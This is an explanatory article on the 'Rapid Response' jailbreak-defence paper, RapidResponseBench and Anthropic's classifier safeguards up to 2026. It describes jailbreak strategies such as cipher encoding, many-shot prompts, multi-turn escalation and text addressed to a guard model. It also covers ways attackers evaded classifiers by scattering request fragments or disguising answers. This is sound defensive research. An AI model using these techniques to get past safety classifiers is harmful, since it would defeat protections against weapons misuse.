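# The Rapid Response jailbreak paper and the case for adaptive over static defences

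## Why static defences kept breaking and what the paper proposed

*Rapid Response* is a paper about preventing the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alwin Peng, Julian Michael, Henry Sleight, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma published it in November 2024. Peng started the work at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. The team came from MATS, New York University and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Nobody had yet built a safeguard that determined attackers could not get past, so the paper proposed that developers stop depending on one. It argued that they should also watch for new attacks and learn to block each whole class of them after seeing a handful of examples.

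### Jailbreaks, safety training and guards

Language models learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone do serious harm, so developers add safety training. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, which include refusals of dangerous requests. The trained model mostly refuses such requests when they are asked in an ordinary way. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to get help that its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks put the request into a cipher, some hide it inside another task, and some build up to it over a long conversation. The worst kind for a developer is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, because an attacker who has one doesn't need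 to find a new jailbreak for each question.

Many developers add a second layer of defence, a separate model called a classifier or guard that reads the user's input or the main model's output and decides whether to block it. An input guard runs before the main model starts writing, so users can still watch the answer appear word by word. Guards miss some attacks, which researchers measure as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. They also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Evaluating a guard requires both measures, because a guard that blocked every request would stop every attack but be useless.

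Either layer is a static defence if the developer builds it before release to withstand all attacks and leaves it unchanged when new ones appear.

### The record as it stood in 2024

The Rapid Response paper's case against relying on static defences was mostly historical, and most of that history came from image recognition. The paper cites Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), in which he presents the history as a warning. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that they could take a photograph of a tabby cat, which a leading model recognised with 88% confidence, and alter the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference but the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and the method for making them was very simple. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error,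 while the attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error. Anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it, which should have made defences easy to check.

Carlini counted more than nine thousand papers in the field but saw "very limited progress". On a standard set of small photographs, the best defences' accuracy under attack had barely risen in four years. He also demonstrated a break of a defence from that year's top computer security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly, but changing one character of the attack code, so that it pushed images in the opposite direction, cut accuracy under attack to 5%.

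In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken all thirteen of the defences they examined from leading machine learning conferences. They used adaptive attacks, which are tuned to a known defence and are unrelated to the adaptive defence that Peng and colleagues propose. The defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own work but missed the weaknesses that the outside team found. Tramèr and colleagues chose their cases for teaching, so the result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. It does show that a defence can pass its designers' tests and expert review and still be broken with tools that existed before it was built.

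The example from language models was representation rerouting, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to refusal training and to patching specific attacks. It acts on the model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output as it begins. Peng and colleagues count it among the state-of-the-art methods that substantially improved robustness, but note that attackers publicly broke it within hours of release. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate against it, though they assumed an attacker with much more access than a chatbot's user has. The method may still be useful, since a defence can make attacks slower and harder without preventing them. But if a model has dangerous knowledge, one person who spends a few hours breaking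 the defence may be enough to cause harm.

Carlini was unsure how far the record on image defences applied to text. Text offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs than an image does, which might make defence easier. But Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and did not think anyone could do that for a language model. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged the situation for language models worse than it had been for images. Carlini and Tramèr are both co-authors of that paper, so these views are hardly independent. Others can repeat the breaks, but the forecast that language model defences would fail as image defences had was the judgement of a fairly small circle, and classifiers did improve a good deal in the following years.

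A fixed defence is also weak in principle. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, pointed out that researchers usually score a model on inputs drawn independently of one another, while a real attacker can find one mistake and repeat it. Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction r of inputs and the attacker gets m attempts. The attacker needs about 1/r attempts to find the first mistake and succeeds on every attempt after that, so the error rate under attack is (m − 1/r)/m. If r is 2% and m is ten thousand, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and succeeds on the other 9,950. To hold the attacker to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand, and with enough attempts, any ordinary error rate above zero leads to almost total failure. Goodfellow concluded that the model had to become a moving target that keeps changing after deployment.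 A universal jailbreak is a repeatable mistake of this kind, and people can also post it online.

### The loop

The proposal of Peng and colleagues is a cycle that runs for as long as the model is in service:

1. The developer monitors the deployed model and finds a few successful examples of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many variants of each example.
3. The developer updates the guard on the examples and variants, mixed with harmless requests so that it does not start blocking everything.
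4. The updated guard goes into service, and the monitoring continues.

For its first step, the Rapid Response paper explicitly assumes that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, but not while the model is writing it. The reliable checks may be too slow or too expensive to run live, particularly if they involve human reviewers. The developer therefore uses a fast but fallible check on live answers and learns from a slower review afterwards.

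The second step is jailbreak proliferation. The generating model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and then writes new prompts in the same style that aim at other harmful requests. A guard trained only on the original prompt might memorise its wording, but hundreds of variants give it a better chance of learning the strategy. In the paper's tests, the best method needed only one example of each strategy to cut the success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on altered versions.

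The parts of this approach are familiar. Adversarial training also feeds attacks back into a model as training data, and automated red-teaming also uses one language model to write attacks on another. But developers mostly do these things before release, and they use red-teaming to find attacks that are new and as varied as possible. Proliferation starts from an attack that has already worked on the live system and generates others close to it. The developer doesn't have to guess what attackers will come up with, but some attackers will succeed first.

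### Where the idea came from

Spam defences had worked this way for years. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount how spammers began hiding their text inside images in 2005. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures. Spammers added random noise to defeat both, and defenders then trained classifiers on visual features. Biggio and Roli list timely detection and frequent retraining as the core of reactive defence, and suggest automating part of it. They also insist that reactive defence cannot stop an attack nobody has seen before, and want designers to simulate attacks in advance as well. They describe how an attacker who knows that a filter learns from incoming spam can fill that spam with ordinary words until the filter starts discarding legitimate mail. A guard that retrains on observed jailbreaks is open to the same kind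 of attack.

The theoretical case is older. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues modelled a defender who spreads a limited budget over the routes into a system and sees a route only after someone has attacked through it. They compared this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance but must commit to a fixed plan. If the reactive defender gradually shifts budget towards the attacked routes, then given enough rounds, the attacker's return per unit of cost comes arbitrarily close to the return against the best fixed plan. The result assumes that the budget can move without penalty and that the defender can survive any single attack. They studied budget allocation and deliberately left out the patch-by-patch contest between attacker and defender that jailbreaks present.

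AI developers had the idea in outline before the paper. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) has a clause headed "Rapid response to model vulnerabilities". For future models dangerous enough to need its third level of protections, the company promised to patch any jailbreak that enabled catastrophic harm promptly, for example within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. (Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, so the wording is of historical interest.)

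The closest forerunner is *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It suggests an "automated quick response system" that would read jailbreaking forums, test the latest reports and turn them into training data for classifiers. A human would approve each update, and the developer would guard against poisoned data. Greenblatt thanks Ethan Perez for comments, and Peng and colleagues thank Buck Shlegeris, who contributed to the essay, so the two groups were in contact. For Greenblatt, though, quick response was an optional extra in a scheme built on identity checks, human audits and bans. Peng and colleagues made it their main subject and built a public benchmark to test whether a guard can learn a whole class of attack from one or a few examples without refusing ordinary users, a question earlier versions had left open.

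### What has to be true for it to work

Peng and colleagues name four conditions for rapid response to work. Developers must find new jailbreaks before malicious users have done much with them. Bug bounties and private reporting channels help here. It would also help if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use much the same techniques as those who do. The approach is weakest against an attacker who finds an original technique and keeps it secret. Developers must also respond quickly, which depends largely on organisation, because someone needs the authority to ship an update and a tested pipeline to ship it through. The update method has to generalise beyond the examples, and it has to work against attackers who know how the system adapts and design around it. Peng and colleagues say that such attackers need further research.

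The fourth condition, that each failure be low-stakes, matters more than the other three. Paul Christiano had earlier defined the term precisely in *Low stakes alignment*, an essay about correcting AI systems by retraining them on their errors. A situation is low-stakes if the most damage any one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. Responding faster reduces the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, but not the damage a single decision can do.

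Suppose someone needs six weeks of expert help to make a weapon, with failed attempts to diagnose and new questions every day. If the developer takes two days to notice a jailbreak and one more to block its whole class, each jailbreak works for three days. The project then needs about fourteen in succession, each different enough to get past a guard updated against all the earlier ones. The defence can therefore stop the project even if the first jailbreak succeeds. Greenblatt makes a similar calculation for monitoring combined with bans. If a plot takes 100 queries and the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each, it has a 99.4% chance of catching the plotter before the end. This assumes that the chances are independent, which is generous, since a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may well do so every time. Greenblatt accepts that the scheme fails against someone who can get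 past the monitor consistently, and hopes that bans will leave attackers too few tries to learn how.

Now suppose the attacker needs only one answer, such as a missing step that a capable person can carry out unaided. The monitor's chance of catching the attacker falls from 99.4% to 5%, and even a catch comes too late, because the answer has already gone out. Patching within the hour stops the next person with the same jailbreak but not the first. Anthropic's rule of thumb from 2023 also fails here, because the time it halves is already zero. Rapid response can help only if, by luck, someone has already used the jailbreak for something minor, such as making the model swear, and the developer has noticed and patched it before anyone tries it on something terrible. Otherwise, only the static defences in place at the first attempt can stop the attacker. Peng and colleagues concede that relying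 solely on rapid response may be inadequate in such cases.

Which case describes the real danger depends more on weapons than on language models. Greenblatt, who disclaimed any expertise in biosecurity, assumed that substantial help with a biological weapon would take hundreds of queries, possibly thousands. In a footnote, he allows that between one and thirty very good answers might be enough, and calls this a possible crux. At thirty queries, the same 5% monitor would miss about one plotter in five.

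## The benchmark, the five methods and the results

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on RapidResponseBench, an open-source benchmark that simulates one round of the cycle. They give a defence a few successful jailbreaks of each kind and update it on them. Then they measure how often new jailbreaks of the same kinds succeed, how often altered versions succeed, and how many harmless requests the updated system refuses. The benchmark can show how few jailbreaks a defence needs, but not how quickly a company could find them or ship the update.

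### The attacks and the targets

The attacks follow six published strategies that need no more access than an ordinary user has. Each strategy has an original and an altered version. The original version supplies both the examples that the defence learns from and the in-distribution test, which consists of new attacks of the same kind. The researchers hold back the altered version for the out-of-distribution test, which simulates an attacker who changes a jailbreak after a patch.

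| Strategy | How it works | What the altered version changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers | Adds misspellings, translated words and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task, such as completing code or a table | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to put a warning on harmful answers instead of refusing | Adds a second instruction that pushes towards an answer |
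| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a code | Uses a different code |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a list of 520 requests written by a language model. The researchers drew 100 at random for the training examples, 100 for the in-distribution test and 100 for the out-of-distribution test, with no request in more than one set. This was meant to stop a guard from scoring well by memorising requests, but similar requests can still appear in different sets. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) notes that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. Each set of 100 will contain four or five of these on average, which is probably too few to affect the results much.

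The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small models with downloadable weights, Llama-3-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral. All three were in common use in 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, screened the input to each target, so an attack had to get past both the guard and the target's own safety training. Many-shot jailbreaking initially failed every time because the guard detected the harmful text in the examples. The researchers made it work by adding text addressed to the guard, which is itself a language model and tends to follow instructions. Even then it never succeeded against GPT-4o, so they left that pairing out.

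Peng and colleagues decided whether an attack had succeeded using the judge proposed in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). The judge is Llama-3-70B, a larger Llama model, instructed to classify answers as harmful or not. Peng and colleagues treat its verdicts as the truth, in line with their assumption that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact. In a test by Chao and colleagues, the judge agreed with the majority vote of three experts on 90.7% of 300 exchanges. It labelled 11.6% of the harmless exchanges harmful and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. The experts agreed with each other only about 95% of the time, so the judge came fairly close to human performance.

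The researchers measured false positives on WildChat, a collection of real queries people had sent to ChatGPT. Automatic filters had removed inappropriate content from the version they used.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand

All five defences in the study depend on proliferation, and the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B to write the variants. This model has safety training and might have refused, so they wrote the opening of its answer and let it continue. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. Each attempt used a single reference jailbreak, because they assumed a developer would not know which of the observed jailbreaks belonged to the same class.

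Many of the attempts went wrong. Peng and colleagues show one, based on Skeleton Key, that was supposed to ask for a bomb but asks for a device to warn neighbours in an emergency. Even one of the examples they present as faithful keeps the structure of its attack but asks about a different harm from the one requested. The failures seem to have gone into the training data with the rest, since the sets are large enough to include roughly every attempt. There are about 5,000 jailbreaks and variants for GPT-4o, which has five working strategies, and about 6,000 for each of the other two models, which have six.

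A botched variant may still help a guard learn to recognise the jailbreak's format. But the guard might then learn to block anything written in that format, including harmless requests.

### The five methods

The methods differ in what they do with the variants:

- Regex turns them into text patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, writes a regular expression for each jailbreak and variant, and a program checks that the pattern matches the attack and doesn't match a set of harmless prompts. If the check fails, Claude gets feedback and tries again, up to five attempts in all. The finished filter blocks any prompt that matches any of the patterns.
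- Guard Fine-tuning trains Llama Guard 2 further on the jailbreaks and variants, along with harmless queries.
- Embedding uses a small model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then fits a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) to those numbers. Harmless queries get five times the weight of jailbreaks.
- Guard Few-shot leaves the guard's parameters alone. For each incoming prompt, it finds the five most similar known jailbreaks or variants and shows them to the guard as examples.
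- Defense Prompt doesn't block anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short reminder for each known attack that makes the target model refuse it while still answering a harmless prompt. The system stores these reminders and attaches one to each new prompt according to its similarity to known attacks.

Guard Fine-tuning worked best. The developer combines the 5,000 or 6,000 jailbreaks and variants with an equal number of harmless queries, giving a training set of about 10,000 to 12,000 items. The developer then trains the guard on this set once, in batches of 32, making between 310 and 375 small adjustments to it.

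The training method is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the guard's original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the guard's tables of parameters, the updated guard uses W + 4BA instead, where B and A are tables eight numbers wide on their narrow side. Training changes only B and A. For a square table with 4,096 rows, they hold about 65,000 numbers together, against nearly 17 million in W. A correction this small takes little compute to train, and a developer can easily remove it if it causes trouble.

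The last step is to set the threshold, the guard score above which the system blocks a prompt. After training, the researchers adjusted the threshold until the system refused the same share of requests in the training data as before the update. Otherwise, the attack success rate might have fallen only because the guard had become stricter about everything.

### What happened after one example

With one example of each strategy, Guard Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the in-distribution test and by 93.6% on the out-of-distribution test, averaged over the target models. The rate therefore fell by a factor of 250 (1/0.004) on the first test and about 15.6 (1/0.064) on the second. The abstract gives "greater than 240" for the first figure, presumably from unrounded data. The altered, out-of-distribution attacks kept 6.4% of their original success rate, sixteen times the 0.4%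 that the unaltered ones kept. Anthropic also described the effect on out-of-distribution attacks as smaller when it summarised the research in May 2025.

Regex was the other strong method on the in-distribution test, where it cut the success rate more than 15-fold after one example. It did much worse on the altered attacks, as expected, because it matches text and most of the alterations change the text but not the strategy. Embedding also became much less effective. Guard Few-shot held up better than either, and Defense Prompt sometimes did better on the altered attacks than on the originals, perhaps because it relies on the target model to judge the request. All five methods reduced the success of altered attacks, and they generally improved with more examples.

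All five also raised the refusal rate on WildChat. Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable, and Guard Fine-tuning had the smallest.

### What proliferation contributed

The researchers then varied the proliferation step, starting from one observed jailbreak per strategy and averaging over both tests. With Guard Fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 12% without proliferation to about 1.3% with 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy. When they used fewer attempts, they repeated the data to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples, not longer training. More variants roughly halved the attack success rates for Regex and Embedding. Defense Prompt beat both Guard Fine-tuning and Regex without proliferation, but it gained little from the variants, and Guard Fine-tuning overtook it.

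Which model wrote the variants mattered less. The researchers tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and ranked them by a broad test of academic knowledge. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the attack success rate against Guard Fine-tuning by about 40%, though some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. The other methods hardly benefited. Peng and colleagues suggest that a knowledge test doesn't measure what makes a model good at writing variants, such as how varied its output is and how easily one can get past its safety training. These results are encouraging for developers, because producing more variants takes only computing time and a mid-sized open model was good enough to write them.

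The 1.3% figure also allows a rough estimate of how many attacks the headline numbers are based on. If the two tests began with similar success rates, cuts of 99.6% and 93.6% would leave an average of 3.4% of the starting rate, which equals 1.3% if the starting rate was near 40%. Each test has about 1,700 attacks (17 working pairs of strategy and model, with 100 requests each), so about 650 per test would have succeeded before the update. Afterwards, two or three of the unaltered attacks and about forty of the altered ones would still succeed. One more surviving unaltered attack would lower the 250-fold reduction to about 180-fold, so the larger multiple is best read as "almost none got through", while the 15-fold figure is less sensitive to chance.

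### How hard the test was

The researchers designed the alterations themselves, generated the attacks in advance and ran the same attacks against every defence, so nobody tailored an attack to the updated guard. Chao and colleagues warn that replaying attacks made for an undefended model gives only a lower bound on how often a defence would fail in the worst case. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), testing only against fixed attacks makes a robust defence look "deceptively easy" to build. As in Goodfellow's argument, an average over 1,700 attacks does not describe a real attacker's chances, because that attacker needs to find only one of the forty or so alterations that still worked.

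The altered attacks may also have been less new to the guard than the name "out-of-distribution" suggests. Guard Fine-tuning trains on all the strategies together, and several of the alterations borrow from a neighbouring strategy. The altered PAIR attacks add translated words, misspellings and stray characters, which the original ReNeLLM attacks already use. The altered Crescendo attacks encode the user's messages, and the guard has already trained on encoded requests from the Cipher family. The altered many-shot attacks use more examples, which is not a very new idea either. Some of the generalisation was therefore between strategies that the guard had seen, and the test does not separate this from generalisation to something unfamiliar. A fairer test would leave a whole family and its tricks out of training, though a developer would reasonably reply that real attackers also reuse each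 other's tricks.

*Rapid Response* assumes that jailbreaks are detected, which is itself a difficult problem. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested detection in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, which supports the case against static defences. Retraining the detector each week on its own labels, with no new human labels, largely prevented the decline, but this works only while jailbreaks change gradually.

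A monitor built to find unfamiliar jailbreaks tests what a prompt does. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, attaches it to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers those too. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, and it found some kinds of attack that the retrained detector had missed.

A false positive rate of 1% is high for a service with many users. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak. Out of a million prompts, the monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 jailbreaks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Piet and colleagues suggest that the monitor may be better suited to helping human analysts find new threats than to automatic retraining. Rapid response makes such mistakes more harmful, because proliferation can turn one mislabelled conversation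 into a thousand training examples. A human check would prevent most of that but slow the response. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector and sent everything in one message, which leaves out attacks like Crescendo.

RapidResponseBench tests only defences that act on the input, which Peng and colleagues chose because they are fast. But an input guard has to recognise a coded request without seeing the answer, which may be in plain English. Llama Guard 2 can also process only 8,192 tokens, or fragments of words, so the researchers cut the middle out of longer prompts before the guard checked them. A guard that also checked the output might do better on both coded requests and long prompts. The experiments don't show how much better, or whether a few examples would be enough to update it.

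The evidence on false positives is the weakest. The harmless queries in the training data came from WildChat, and so did the queries used to measure refusals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so part of the good result may come from training the guard on that collection. WildChat is also an easy test, because the filters had already removed the queries most likely to look suspicious. The people most at risk of a wrongful refusal are those with legitimate questions near a forbidden subject, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a fraud. *JailbreakBench*, which supplied the judge, also contains 100 harmless requests that each match a harmful one in subject. Measuring refusals on those would have better shown how often the updated guard wrongly refuses such users.

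## How Anthropic used the idea, 2025 to January 2026

Sleight, Perez and Sharma, three of the five *Rapid Response* authors, also worked on a static defence with Tony Wang, John Hughes and others. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* came out in December 2024, a month after *Rapid Response*. It examines whether defending against jailbreaks becomes manageable if a developer tries to block help with only one thing, in this case making a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training and guards on the input or output all let some attacks through. A classifier that read the whole transcript did better, but it still failed in some circumstances.

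### Constitutional Classifiers

In the next attempt, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put far more work into training the classifiers. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Peng, Perez and Sharma worked on the paper, and Peng helped lead the classifier training.

The method starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model that was not trained to refuse then writes both allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Other steps translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model also generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. This resembles proliferation,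 but it happens before release. The team trained two classifiers on the results and a pool of harmless queries. The input classifier reads the prompt, while the output classifier updates its score with every token of the answer and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that did this, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

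The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These modest increases were measured on the second version, but the thousands of hours of human attacks had been directed at the first, so it was still unclear whether a version practical enough to deploy would hold up against determined people.

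In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got through all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which made the challenge easier than a real attack.

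Anthropic also deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, and noted that on a real service it could investigate users who kept setting them off and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The challenge therefore tested a static defence, which lasted five days before anyone got answers to every question. Circuit breakers had lasted only hours, but five days is still too short for a product that stays in service for months.

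Sharma and colleagues wrote that continued testing would probably reveal more weaknesses, and cited Peng and colleagues for rapid response as one of the defences that might be needed alongside the classifiers. Anthropic's interest in rapid response predates both papers. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 with four layers of safeguards, the last of which is jailbreak detection with "rapid response procedures". If a patch wasn't ready at once, Anthropic would strengthen the safety instructions in the model's prompt, much as the Defense Prompt method does.

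### Rapid response in a real deployment

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter protections against theft of the model and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it couldn't rule that out. The classifiers used to block help with weapons initially covered only biological weapons.

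Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time set seven criteria for the safeguards on an ASL-3 model, and one of them was "rapid remediation". The company had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. The 2023 version had suggested a deadline, but the new criterion left the speed to the company's judgement. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) called the research by Peng and colleagues "an important part of why we believe rapid remediation is feasible".

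Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's own test of the idea. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the human attacks on the prototype and split them by date into an earlier and a later half. After training on proliferated data from the earlier half, the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, a factor of about 20.

This is a harder test than RapidResponseBench in one important way, because the attackers were people competing for money, not the researchers themselves, and by the later weeks they had seen which of their earlier attempts failed. Splitting the data by date meant that Anthropic trained only on what it would have had at that point, whereas a random split would have put some of the attackers' later ideas into the training data.

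The test still doesn't show how attackers would adapt to the updated classifier, because the people who wrote the later prompts never faced it. The campaign also used the same ten questions throughout, and many participants presumably contributed to both halves, so some of the later prompts may be reworkings of earlier ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which covers the next generation of the system, avoided part of this problem in one test by using only prompts from people whose work had never gone into the training data. Anthropic's test also drew on half of a large campaign, so it provides little evidence about the claim that one or a few examples are enough.

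Anthropic doesn't say which safeguards the 11% starting point assumes. On a sample of prompts from the same campaign, Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of about 14% against a model with safety training alone and 0.5% against one with both classifiers. The grading may have differed, but 11% looks much closer to the rate without classifiers. If the 11% assumes no classifiers, much of the twentyfold improvement may come from adding a good one, and patching a classifier that already works well might achieve less.

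False positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. RapidResponseBench had no measurement of this kind. The result is not very reassuring, since the updated classifier would block about one in five of these questions. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably fix this. A single rise of 3.6 points might be acceptable, but Anthropic did not report how a long series of patches would affect people who ask such questions for their work.

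### How long a jailbreak would last

Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days more. Anthropic therefore planned two tiers of response. It could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but an attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might require a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months. The choice would depend on how widely known the jailbreak was, how well it worked, how much the fix would cost and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

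Anthropic forecast that strong, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It gave reasons but no calculation. A simple formula shows what the forecast requires:

exposure = days to patch ÷ days between new jailbreaks

Suppose a new public jailbreak of this kind appears every 50 days. If each works for five days, the exposure is one day in ten. If each works for ten days, the limit of the faster tier, the exposure is one day in five. The count must start when the jailbreak becomes public, so every day Anthropic takes to notice it adds to the exposure.

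The slower tier accounts for a larger share of the exposure than of the cases. If nine jailbreaks in ten take five days to patch and the tenth takes sixty, the average is 10.5 days and the exposure is 21%, about double what it would be without the hard case. (The formula counts a day twice if two jailbreaks work on it. If jailbreaks appear at random times, the exact figure is 1 − e^(−0.21), or 19%.) Cutting the ordinary patches from five days to one would reduce the average to 6.9 days, and halving the time for the hard case would reduce it almost as much, to 7.5 days.

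How much a given exposure helps attackers depends on how much help they need. If public jailbreaks work one day in ten, someone who relies on them and needs 42 days of help would take about 420 days to get it, but someone who needs a single answer only has to wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which is a version of the low-stakes condition from the 2024 paper. It acknowledged that someone might get a good plan in a short time and carry it out without the model. It "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis and said that its protection against them was weaker.

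The forecast also leaves out secret jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy a strong one well before the many other people looking for them did. It offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour if finding one takes 50 hours. That is good pay, but the argument holds only if attackers and bounty hunters find much the same jailbreaks.

Not every jailbreak is equally useful. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. The group with an unrestricted model did significantly better than the group with only internet search. The group with a guarded model and a working jailbreak did not do significantly better than the search group, which suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers worse. The trial had only eight people in each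 group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do the same damage.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic they run on. Anthropic had said it would consider an outage that let harmful answers through somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. This gap doesn't contradict a forecast about public jailbreaks, but retraining the classifiers would not have closed it.

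### What became of the requirement

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer has a separate rapid remediation criterion. It commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. It lists bug bounties and threat intelligence as ways of assessing jailbreaks, but doesn't list patching them. According to an appendix, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. The closest remaining equivalent to the old criterion is a recommendation to the whole industry that jailbreaks should not be able to defeat safeguards "reliably, sustainably".

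Anthropic seems to have continued the practice. A risk report it published in 2026 has a section on rapid response and another on the availability and repair of universal jailbreaks. Under the new policy, the company must either keep to the practices it describes in these reports or track and report noteworthy changes, so it would have to disclose a slower patching process. This commitment is weaker than the one in the first version of the policy. Under that version, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place.

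### A stronger and cheaper classifier

By January 2026 Anthropic had found two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering fragments of it through harmless material. They could also have the model answer in a disguised form that sometimes made sense only next to the question. The output classifier did not have access to the question, so training it on more generated examples of such attacks could not fully solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues instead changed the design to use an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, much as Wang and colleagues' transcript classifier had done. This redesign belonged to the slower tier. Word substitution, one way to disguise an answer, had already been among the winning techniques in the public challenge eleven months earlier.

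The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older pair. To reduce this, the team added a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the main model already computes while it writes. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computing and sends the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing of the exchange classifier alone, or 3.5% of what the older pair needed.

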